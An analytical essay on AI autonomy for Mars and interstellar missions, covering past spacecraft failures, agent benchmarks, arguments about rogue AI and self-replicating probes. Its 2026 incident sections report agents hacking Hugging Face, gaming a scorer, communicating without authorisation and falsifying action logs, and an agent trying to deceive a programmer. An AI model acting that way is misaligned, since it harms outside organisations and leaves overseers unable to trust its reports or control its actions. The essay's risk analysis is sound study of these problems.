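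The paper reviews two families of AI. Symbolic systems reason from explicit rules, so engineers can follow what they do, but they fail abruptly in situations the rules do not cover. Neural networks learn from examples and can adapt, but their workings are opaque even to their builders. Ellery favours combining the two. The slides describe one such method, the knowledge-based neural network, which translates a set of rules into a network's starting weights and then trains the network on new data. Ellery finds it promising because the initial rules keep later learning within bounds. That claim is rather too strong, since ordinary training can move the weights far from their starting values unless an added constraint keeps them close.

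The other difficulty is a lack of training data. Ellery's talk abstract, *Hybrid Symbolic-Neural Approaches to Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Missions*, warns that examples from other planetary systems will be scarce. Like Hein and Baxter, Ellery assumes that skills learned near the Sun will transfer poorly, and Ellery's group had trouble with such transfer in its own work. The abstract and the journal paper both conclude that a successful mission beyond a rapid flyby is unlikely until someone solves these problems. The paper adds that even the flyby would have to do without self-repair.

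Some of the reasons for this verdict are out of date. Ellery objects that neural networks cannot learn from single examples, but large language models, which Universe Today describes as outside the paper's scope, can often pick up a new task from one or two examples in their input. The conclusion may still hold. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that leading general-purpose systems did very well on hard problems in mathematics and coding but struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work, both of which a warden would need to do every day. These findings apply to systems from early 2026, which developers have since improved, and nobody has tested any system on repairing a spacecraft over years.

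Much useful fault handling works around a fault without repairing it. The Planetary Report, the Planetary Society's magazine, describes work showing that AI could have reduced the loss of data if a wind sensor had failed on InSight, a NASA lander on Mars. The software would have made better use of the remaining measurements, but the sensor would have stayed broken. A craft can keep compensating this way until it runs out of working parts to rely on.

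Software needs repair as well. According to Ellery's slides, released software averages 11 bugs per thousand lines of code, which space agencies reduce to 0.11 by thorough checking. At that rate, a million lines would still contain about 110 bugs, some of which might appear only after a rare combination of events.

### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

NASA encountered such a bug the first time it gave an AI control of a spacecraft. The AI, Remote Agent, was a program that planned and carried out activities on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Operators gave the program goals instead of detailed commands. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule, and its executive carried out the schedule. A third component, Livingstone, compared the craft's behaviour with a model of how it should behave, diagnosed faults and suggested remedies.

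Remote Agent took control of the probe just after 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. NASA put the probe more than 96.5 million kilometres from Earth at the time, which makes the minimum round-trip signal delay nearly 11 minutes. The program handled a simulated instrument failure and met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives. At 7 the next morning, the team saw that something was wrong. According to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999), which carried JPL's status report, the first sign was that the program had not ordered the ion engine to shut down on time.

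The executive had stopped. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, traces the cause to a deadlock, in which two strands of the program running at the same time each waited for an event that only the other could produce. The programmers had left out a safeguard that should have kept one strand from interrupting the other at a critical point. Without it, a very unlikely coincidence of timing could leave both strands waiting for ever.

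The same group had found the same kind of error two years earlier in a different part of the executive. A monitoring routine checked whether anything on the craft had changed and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change occurred between the check and the sleep, the wake-up signal came too early to have any effect, and the routine went to sleep and missed the change. The fix was to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt, but nobody had applied it to the part that failed in flight.

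The team ran more than 300 hours of system tests without triggering the error, which appeared in flight in less than a day. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that little testing was possible under realistic conditions. They could complete only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best ground replicas of the spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues had caught the earlier error by model checking, in which a program works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. Their models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and the computer needed at most 20 seconds to search one. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks.

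The rest of the spacecraft was healthy, and the stuck executive still responded to low-level commands, which engineers used to collect information before they halted the experiment. They found the cause by late that afternoon, and a new six-hour run on the Friday achieved the remaining objectives. The team had also written a patch, but the mission's managers chose not to send it. Nobody had tested it enough, and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again, so they judged that a new fault introduced by the patch was a greater risk than another deadlock.

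Operators never lost control of Deep Space 1 as a whole. Its ordinary flight software sat between Remote Agent and the spacecraft, and either a single command from Earth or the onboard fault protection could switch the experiment off. Nayak and colleagues thought this had helped a good deal to persuade the project to accept the AI at all. The case is good evidence that an autonomous controller can pass long tests and then stop within a day, and that its builders can fix it when signals take only minutes to reach it. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems. Although the planning was sophisticated, the fault was an ordinary programming error of a kind that any software with parallel tasks can contain. Model checking worked because the relevant code was about 3,000 lines long and had a precise specification, and no comparable exhaustive check exists for a large neural network.

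### Failures with short delays, and a repair with a long one

Delay played almost no part in three other well-known failures. Clementine, an American probe, had finished mapping the Moon in May 1994 and was preparing to visit an asteroid when a computer malfunction fired its thrusters. They kept firing until they had used up the fuel for controlling its orientation, leaving the craft spinning at about 80 revolutions a minute. This ended the asteroid visit, even though signals took only about a second to reach the probe. A fault that can use up an irreplaceable supply in minutes gives operators very little time to respond, even near Earth. Clementine's computer was simple, so its failure is not evidence about the judgement of a better one, but the same risk applies to any AI, however clever, that controls such thrusters without an independent cut-off.

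In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name) tried to approach an old satellite in Earth orbit without human help. Its estimate of its own position and speed went wrong, it used too much fuel, and it bumped into the satellite it was meant to circle. NASA's mishap investigators found that the collision-avoidance function relied on the same faulty navigation data as everything else. The ground crew could only watch, because the designers had given the craft no means of receiving commands during the mission. Of these cases, DART is the closest to the worry about capable systems, because it kept acting and each action was reasonable given the data its software was using. A more capable navigator might have noticed that its sensors contradicted each other, or it might have explained the contradiction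 away.

Galaxy 15, an Intelsat communications satellite, stopped responding to commands in April 2010, although signals take only about 0.12 seconds to reach its orbit. It kept relaying signals at full power as it drifted along the belt of geostationary satellites, and operators of neighbouring satellites had to work around it to avoid interference. In December it lost its lock on the Sun and its batteries ran down. The loss of power reset its electronics, and it accepted commands again. A breakdown alone had caused a complete loss of control for more than eight months, on a satellite with nothing resembling AI. Its recovery owed a lot to luck. A satellite that keeps running out of power will eventually restart, but an AI that can maintain its own power supply might never do so.

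Engineers repaired Voyager 1's data fault of November 2023 despite a one-way signal delay of about 22.5 hours. After months of unreadable transmissions, they got the probe to send a copy of the memory in the computer that packages its data, and found that about 3 per cent of that memory was corrupt, probably because one chip had failed. They could not replace the chip, and no single free space was large enough for the code it had held, so they split the code into pieces, stored these in different places and corrected the references between them. They sent the first piece on 18 April 2024 and learned two days later that it had worked.

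The engineers had decades of documents, and the probe had spare memory and could wait while they tried one idea after another. Even if the diagnosis had needed only five exchanges with the craft, signal travel alone would have taken more than 42 years at Proxima Centauri. Relocating code around a dead chip is well within what present AI systems can attempt, and an onboard system would not have to wait for signals from Earth. It is less clear that anyone should let it rewrite the memory of the only working radio link, since Deep Space 1's managers would not send even a patch written by their own staff.

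### How long present AI agents stay on course

None of these spacecraft carried anything like a present-day AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Tests on Earth give some idea of how reliably such agents work over long periods. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent started with 500 dollars, paid a fee of two dollars a day, and had to order stock, set prices and keep track of deliveries. Each step was easy, but it was hard to keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time.

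The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with more money on average than the one human who tried the task. But every model broke down in some runs. Sometimes a model misread a delivery date, concluded that an order had failed to arrive, and never resumed selling. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving the account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Failures did not cluster at the point where the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

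Those models date from early 2025. Andon Labs later introduced a harder version that covers a simulated year, and in February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the same $500 into about $8,000 on average. Collapse in the middle of a run is evidently a much smaller problem now. But an average profit can hide an occasional disaster, and a greenhouse that has lost its air can't recover the way a shop can after a bad month.

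The other common measure is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tasks, which are mostly self-contained pieces of software work, cannot give reliable measurements above that length. Bengio and colleagues, writing about earlier models, used the higher standard of tasks that agents complete reliably, and gave about half an hour of a programmer's time.

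A horizon of 16 hours measures the size of a job by how long it would take a person, not how long the agent can operate before it breaks down. The agent may finish such a job in one hour. Voyager's computers have run since 1977 on jobs that take moments, and a long mission for an agent could also consist largely of short routine jobs, with a fresh start after each. The horizon matters when a repair is itself a long job, such as diagnosing a fault that shows up in three subsystems at once, and when errors in one job carry over into the next.

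The 50 per cent in the definition matters too. Suppose, as a rough model, that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work and never recovers from one. With a horizon of $H$, its chance of completing a job of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

With $H$ at 16 hours, an agent would succeed at a 40-hour week's work about 18 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent success rate, the job could last at most about 14 minutes. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the model underestimates their success on long jobs. But a life-support system that needs thousands of repairs would require a success rate far above 99 per cent, which METR's headline figure was never meant to measure.

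### Whether an isolated AI could go "insane"

Universe Today's article ends with the question of whether an AI cut off from civilisation for generations might suffer, break down or go "insane". The journalist added this question after describing Ellery's paper, and the article gives no evidence that isolation harms an AI. The comparison is with human crews, who suffer from isolation because people need company. A model that has fixed weights and is switched off between tasks is the same after a century as after a day, provided its memory chips are intact.

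A running system collects notes, learns and suffers hardware errors, and any of these could make its behaviour strange. The collapses in *Vending-Bench* are the nearest thing to an observed example. A wrong belief that the agent kept building on explains them better than loneliness does, because they happened within hours of computing, in a simulation full of suppliers and customers to write to.

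The article calls the question untestable. Engineers couldn't test a whole century-long voyage, but they could test parts of it. They could run identical copies of a system through the same long simulated mission, send regular messages from outside to only some of them, and see whether the others make more errors. They could also corrupt a little of the memory in some copies, as radiation would. When a copy began to behave oddly, they could restore its original software and wipe its accumulated notes. If the odd behaviour stopped, the cause was something the copy had learned or stored, and periodic restarts might be enough to prevent it. If it continued, they would look at the hardware or the simulated situation. On a real voyage, a restart might also erase what the system had learned about keeping an ageing ship in repair, since that knowledge could be mixed up with the notes that led it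 astray.

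## The argument that a distant system could turn against its operators

Spacecraft have broken down many times, so breakdown needs no special argument. No spacecraft is known to have gone rogue. The case that one might do so rests on five premises:

1. Work far from Earth needs AI systems with broad and capable autonomy.
2. The goals a system learns in training can differ from the intended ones, and the difference may show only in new conditions.
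3. Many different goals give a system a reason to keep running and gather resources.
4. Correction from Earth arrives late.
5. The system commands enough industry to do lasting harm.

All five premises have to be true of the same system. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. The premises are not fully independent, because a mission ambitious enough to need a very capable AI would probably also give it a lot of machinery. Even if all five are true, it follows only that a system could turn against its operators, not that it will.

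### How much autonomy the work needs

Fairly narrow software can aim a probe's camera as it flies past a planet, take pictures and send them home, so the first interstellar missions might never carry the kind of system the argument is about. A Mars settlement could also avoid one by using separate, simple controllers for air, water and power. These controllers can fail, but they are too limited to pursue an unintended aim competently.

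Simple software is less suited to longer and more varied work. An onboard workshop would let Hein and Baxter's Explorer probe do more kinds of work, but the probe would still handle unfamiliar surroundings poorly. Builders who want a habitat at the destination therefore have a reason to send a more adaptable system.

Operators might also give AI systems more autonomy when they don't need to. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, expects that armed forces and competing companies may do this because autonomy makes the systems more effective. Companies racing to mine or settle Mars could be under the same pressure, although they or their regulators could decide against granting more autonomy.

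### Goals that look right until conditions change

Developers cannot write a goal such as "keep the settlers healthy" directly into a modern AI system. Instead, they reward behaviour that seems to serve the goal, and the system learns from the rewards. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The first, goal misspecification, occurs when the goal developers set is an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human judges that its answers were correct, without making it more accurate.

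The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a different goal from the one intended in training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Going to the coin and going to that location had been the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not have told by watching which the agent had learned.

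A similar mistake could go unnoticed for years in a habitat. Suppose developers train an AI in thousands of simulated Mars habitats where healthy settlers and full oxygen tanks always go together. The AI may learn to keep the tanks full rather than to keep the settlers healthy. Nobody would notice until an accident forced the settlers to draw down the tanks and the AI rationed their air.

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may solve this problem before anyone launches such a system. Bengio and colleagues list several approaches, including more varied training, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and AI systems that supervise other AI systems. This objection is stronger for interstellar probes than for Mars, because a Founder is probably many decades away, while the first Mars settlers could bring whatever AI was available.

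Better testing would not remove the difficulty entirely. If a system completes 3,000 simulated missions without a serious failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand (three divided by the number of trials). That holds only for conditions like the simulated ones, and the premise is about conditions nobody thought to simulate. Bengio and colleagues also found that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not predict what they do afterwards.

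In his essay, Bengio responds to the hope of future progress by pointing out that nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system well enough. He adds that a slight misalignment could do great harm if the system were much more powerful than the people around it. These are reasons for caution before a launch, but they don't show that the problem will still be unsolved when a launch becomes possible.

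### Reasons to keep running and gather resources

Even an AI that cared only about photographing craters might be dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more of it if it is running, has energy and materials, and can control its surroundings. Bengio's essay describes these means as subgoals that a system could adopt while working out how to do what people asked of it.

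A simple calculation shows where the idea gets its force. Suppose a machine can reach $n$ different outcomes if it keeps running and only one if it switches off. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, the share of possible goals that favour staying on is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine outcomes, that is 90 per cent. The calculation assumes nothing about the machine's feelings or any instinct to survive.

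The calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions. It counts each way of staying on as a separate outcome, and if they are all counted as one, the share falls to half. It also draws goals at random, whereas developers select them and may select for a willingness to stop.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow found that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open. But Gallow did not find a general bias toward the other means usually listed, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

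This criticism weakens the claim that almost any capable AI would try to gather power, but it is less reassuring about a Founder. A Founder's job requires it to repair itself, find ore, generate power and keep going for decades, so its builders would deliberately train it to do these things. Bengio's essay advises against giving AI systems a survival instinct, but a probe that has to maintain itself between the stars needs something with much the same effect. The risk then depends on whether the system also learned when to stop. Even if it had a reason to resist being switched off, whether it would do so depends on other factors too.

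### Late correction and people on the spot

The delay in commands from Earth gives a system more time to act on a wrong goal. The delay hardly matters on Mars if the settlers have the authority and means to overrule the system.

Their position would be weaker than it sounds, though, because they might depend on the system for air, power, information about faults, and the expertise to judge its advice. A settlement of 50 people is unlikely to include several AI specialists, and it could not shut down its life support for two weeks while experts investigated. An Explorer would have no one on site, and neither would a Founder, at least until it had built somewhere for people to live.

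### Industry on site and distance from Earth

Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it can do: how critical the equipment is, what resources and channels the system can act through, and what it has permission to do. An AI running a habitat could rate high on all three if it controlled the air supply, had access to every valve and had authority to act in an emergency. A flyby probe would rate low on all three and could at worst waste its mission.

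Distance protects people on Earth from a rogue system better than almost any other safeguard. A craft launched by a system at Proxima Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach Earth. Light from the launch would arrive about 38 years before the craft, although astronomers would have to notice it. An AI in a data centre on Earth, by contrast, may be a few network connections away from banks, laboratories and power stations.

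That protection does not extend to the settlers, and the distance that shields Earth also prevents it from sending them help. Distance does not block messages either, and Bengio's essay warns that a rogue AI without a robotic body could still do harm by manipulating people. Operators who had relied on a system's reports for years would be exposed to that. But the objection does narrow the conclusion considerably. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as one that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. A system that killed everyone in a Martian town of a thousand would fall far short of that definition, and the argument from distance gives little reason to expect a larger catastrophe unless the machines could multiply.

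The argument therefore applies to some missions much more than others. The entries below are judgements based on the designs, not measurements.

| Mission | Broad autonomy needed | People on site | Industry under its command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstellar flyby | Little | None | None |
| Explorer in orbit | Some | None | A small workshop |
| Mars settlement | Useful but avoidable | Yes | Life support and construction |
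| Founder | A great deal | None at first | Mining, manufacturing and habitats |

The Founder fits the premises best and is also the furthest from being built. The designers of a Mars settlement can still decide how far two of the premises hold by limiting what the AI controls and giving local operators a way to run the settlement without it.

### Freezing a system or letting it learn

The second premise concerns the goals a system has at launch, but on a long mission designers also have to decide whether those goals can change afterwards. They could freeze the system, so that nothing it experiences alters its goals or skills. This prevents drift, but a frozen system, like the Explorer, could not adapt. It would also keep any flaw it had at launch, so an AI that had learned to protect oxygen tanks instead of people would continue to do so.

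A system that learns could correct such a mistake, or acquire a new one. How far it drifts depends on whether the changes cancel out. Suppose a machine balances output against safety, and each year of learning shifts the weight it gives to output by 1 per cent. If the shifts go up or down at random, the weight will typically be within about 20 per cent of its starting value after 400 years. If every shift goes up, the weight will be more than 50 times its starting value ($1.01^{400}$).

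A system that learns from output alone will tend to learn to skip safety checks. A factory that skips a check produces slightly more and, on most days, has no accident, so the results will repeatedly favor skipping it.

Letting a system learn facts while its goals stay fixed is an imperfect compromise, because goals refer to things in the world, and learning changes how the system identifies those things. Suppose a Philosopher has a fixed rule against contaminating any planet that has life. If its idea of life is also fixed, it might fail to recognize organisms unlike those on Earth and land on their planet. If it can revise that idea, the rule could come to cover more or fewer planets than it did at launch, even with the same wording.

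Another compromise is to have the system propose changes and wait until Earth approves them. On Mars, each approval would take at most 44 minutes of signal travel plus the review time. At Proxima Centauri, each exchange would take at least eight and a half years, so a system that needed an answer before preparing its next change could make only about 47 changes in 400 years. The reviewers would also change over that time. After 400 years, a frozen system would be carrying out the wishes of people who had died centuries earlier, and their successors might think it had gone astray even though it had not changed.

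There is no evidence about drift over centuries, because no AI system has run for nearly that long. Mathematical examples can show what would happen under given assumptions, but not which assumptions are right.

### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

Evidence about unintended goals comes from much shorter periods. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on difficult cybersecurity problems with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test.

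Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the effort did not raise their scores.

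OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to obtain rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents carried over habits from training where they were allowed to work together. If so, this is a real example of a system carrying behaviour from a setting where it was acceptable into one where it was not.

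The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and information that might be useful to the group, as the theory predicts. But Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, and some crashed or ended their own runs in the process. They did not behave as if their own survival came first. However, an aim shared by hundreds of similar agents can survive the loss of any one of them, so one agent's willingness to stop is little evidence that the group would stop.

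The incident also shows that operators can be slow to respond even without signal delay. The first unauthorised message was sent on 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of the activity in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They had the affected system repaired by 8 July, and agents were back in contact and on the internet that same day. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the full incident came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

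If the system had been on Mars, with the planet at its farthest from Earth, the round-trip light delay would have added 44 minutes to the 68 days OpenAI took to notice the problem. For a problem that develops over weeks, a Mars settlement would gain far more from better monitoring than from a faster link. At Proxima Centauri, the round-trip delay would be about 45 times as long as those 68 days.

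Operators who rely on reports from a distant system have further reason for concern, because agents falsified some of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The cases they found were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at people, though they could not rule out having missed more skilful falsifications. They also used AI to analyse most of the material, and it made errors. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

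A second case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to deceive a programmer into accepting harmful code, but the programmer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

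Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with other models. These rates cannot be applied elsewhere, because the runs were not independent and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual filters. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind.

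In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed by the intended route. This explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs an agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond the task. AISI does not know when the agents recognised that their targets were real, or how far they treated the targets as part of a fictional test. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the activity began. If the test had taken place on Mars and people on Earth had to make the decision, the signal delay alone could have taken up most of that hour.

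### What is missing, and what has changed since February 2026

In February 2026, before either incident, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that current AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They define loss of control strictly, as a system operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

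Researchers had seen simple forms of some of the capabilities a system would need to turn against its operators, mostly in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Experts disagreed about whether these were signs of anything worse. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

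Bengio and colleagues list several gaps in the evidence. Researchers do not have detailed accounts of how a loss of control would unfold or good estimates of how uncertain their forecasts are. They have not agreed on how dangerous a model must be before safeguards become compulsory, and they do not understand how separate capabilities might combine. As a result, they cannot reliably tell whether the behaviour of present systems would develop into loss of control in more capable ones.

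In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly, gave a more worried assessment in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had now come together in a real system. He also chaired the February report, so the two assessments are not entirely independent. The panel also doubts that present safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

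The panel's summary of its findings, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Hugging Face incident would not meet the February definition, because OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the main model once it knew what was happening. But agents have now shown such behaviour against real organisations, in a coordinated form that lasted for days.

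There have been other cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs passed without trouble. The gaps that Bengio and colleagues described also remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk among the subjects that need research.

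### How far evidence from Earth applies elsewhere

The incidents on Earth directly support the second premise because they show that capable systems can pursue aims nobody gave them. The causes that OpenAI and AISI describe do not depend on location, and one of them, impossible tasks, would be common far from Earth. A repair robot with a broken part, no spare and no material to make one is much like an agent that cannot solve its problem by the permitted route. If it was trained never to give up, it may take a replacement from something it has orders to leave alone.

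A distant system's situation would differ from the 2026 incidents in many other ways. The agents in 2026 were doing cybersecurity exercises, where the goal is to break into software, and a system trained to grow vegetables might not have the same habits. They could also reach many weakly protected systems over the internet, whereas a probe could reach only its own. But the internet also has people who can notice what an agent is doing, such as the programmer who refused the harmful code, and there would be no such outsiders near a probe. The incidents involved software rather than mines or factories, so they provide hardly any evidence for the fifth premise.

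Engineers could narrow some of these differences before a launch. They could put an AI in charge of a mock habitat, delay its messages from Earth, and assign it repairs that require dismantling a reserve oxygen plant it has been told to protect. They could compare systems trained to report "this cannot be done" as an acceptable result with systems trained only to succeed. If the second group dismantled the plant more often, designers would know one cause of the behaviour and have a way to reduce it. If neither group dismantled it, the result would be encouraging only for repairs and habitats like those in the trial.

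## Copying errors and runaway growth in self-replicating machines

A rogue system at another star could do little harm beyond its own location unless its machines could multiply and travel. A self-replicating probe would do both. Work by the mathematician John von Neumann, published posthumously in 1966, showed how a machine might build working copies of itself from the materials around it. Nobody has yet built a self-replicating machine that can start from raw rock, so claims about how one would fail rest on mathematical models, comparison with living cells, and argument.

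### How a machine copies itself

A self-replicating probe would carry construction plans in its computer, much as a cell carries them in its DNA. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes a probe that would reach a new star, land on a moon or large asteroid, mine and process the ground, make the machinery it needed, and build several copies of itself, which would fly on to further stars and do the same. Von Neumann's design uses the plans twice. A constructor follows them to build the new machine, and a copier duplicates them without interpreting them, so that the new machine has its own plans.

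If every machine makes one copy per cycle and keeps working, one machine becomes

$$N(n) = 2^n$$

machines after $n$ cycles. That is about a thousand after 10 cycles, a million after 20, and 137 billion after 37, which is more than one for each of the roughly 100 billion stars in the Galaxy. The first probe might cost more than an ordinary one, as Robert Freitas allowed in a study that Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) discusses, but the builder would pay only for the first few.

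Travel time between stars slows this growth. Kowald assumes stars 5 light-years apart, probes flying at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and 500 years to build a copy. Each step then takes 1,000 years, and crossing the Galaxy's roughly 100,000 light-years takes 20 million years. Only the outermost machines find unvisited stars, so the number of stars reached grows at first with the cube of time, and more slowly once the probes fill the thickness of the Galaxy's disc. Unchecked doubling better describes what could happen inside one planetary system, where fresh material is close by.

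Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated the exploration of 200,000 stars by probes whose engines could take them no faster than Voyager 1. A single probe needed about 10 billion years, and self-replicating probes needed 5 to 10 million. When the self-replicating probes also used the stars' gravity to gain speed, they finished in about a million years. These times are optimistic, because the simulated probes copied themselves perfectly, from gas they collected in flight, and always had a complete record of where the others had been.

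### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used this kind of reasoning to argue that no other intelligent civilisation exists in the Galaxy. According to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he estimated that exploring or colonising the Galaxy would take less than 300 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so probes from any much older civilisation should have arrived long ago, but nobody has found one. Tipler still defended the argument in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), on the assumption that a species that starts to expand beyond its planet never stops.

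The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent species would build the probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that the probes would spread like a virus and endanger both their makers and every species they met, and that any civilisation able to build them would see this and refrain.

Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives their result as about $10^{47}$ probes after 150 generations, which would then start to consume one another. Real machines could not reach that number, because the stars of the Galaxy have a combined mass of roughly $10^{41}$ kilograms. Even if all of it were turned into probes, each would weigh only about a milligram. The figure illustrates how quickly doubling exhausts the supply of matter, but it doesn't predict how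 many machines would be built.

Prudence also has to be universal to explain an empty sky. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out, one civilisation that sends such probes is enough to undermine the explanation. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that a civilisation acts as a unit, because a very small group with advanced enough technology could build a probe illegally. If 100 civilisations each had a 99 per cent chance of abstaining for ever, the chance that all would abstain is 37 per cent. For 1,000 civilisations it is about one in 23,000. This assumes their decisions are independent, and Sagan and Newman could answer that an obvious danger would deter all of them.

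One civilization could build self-replicating machines even if all the others refused. This is a good objection to the claim that prudence explains why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, but it gives no reason to think the machines are safe. If anything, it makes the danger harder to manage, because the least careful builder decides the outcome for everyone.

Tipler accepted that copying could go wrong, but expected engineers to design the machines so that a faulty copy would never work. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) supports this view by comparing probe replication with cell division. Filling the Galaxy takes about $10^{11}$ replications, whereas the cells of a human body divide about $10^{16}$ times in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of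 a cancer-like probe arising anywhere in the Galaxy is about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, before counting the benefits of deliberate engineering.

Nicholson and Forgan reject the comparison, because a probe would have many parts as complex as a cell, as well as elaborate software. They still agree with Wiley that the fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. The risk depends on how often copying produces a dangerous change that escapes detection. If this happened once in a trillion copyings, filling the Galaxy with probes would carry about a 10 per cent risk of at least one such change. If it happened once in 10 billion, the builders should expect about ten. No one can estimate the actual rate, because nobody has designed such a probe in detail.

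Wiley also argues that a highly intelligent probe would notice when one of its offspring was harmfully abnormal. That helps only if the parent's standard for what is normal has not changed. A probe whose goals had drifted might reject the healthy copies and keep the ones that shared its fault. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the Sagan–Tipler debate had no clear winner.

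### Copying that does not stop

People use "runaway" for three different failures. Machines may keep copying themselves after their operators want them to stop, they may lose quality with every copy until they no longer work, or they may change into predators that take other machines apart for materials. The second failure is a form of breakdown, and the third is an extreme case of drift. The first requires no copying error, since a machine without a working limit will carry on with its programme.

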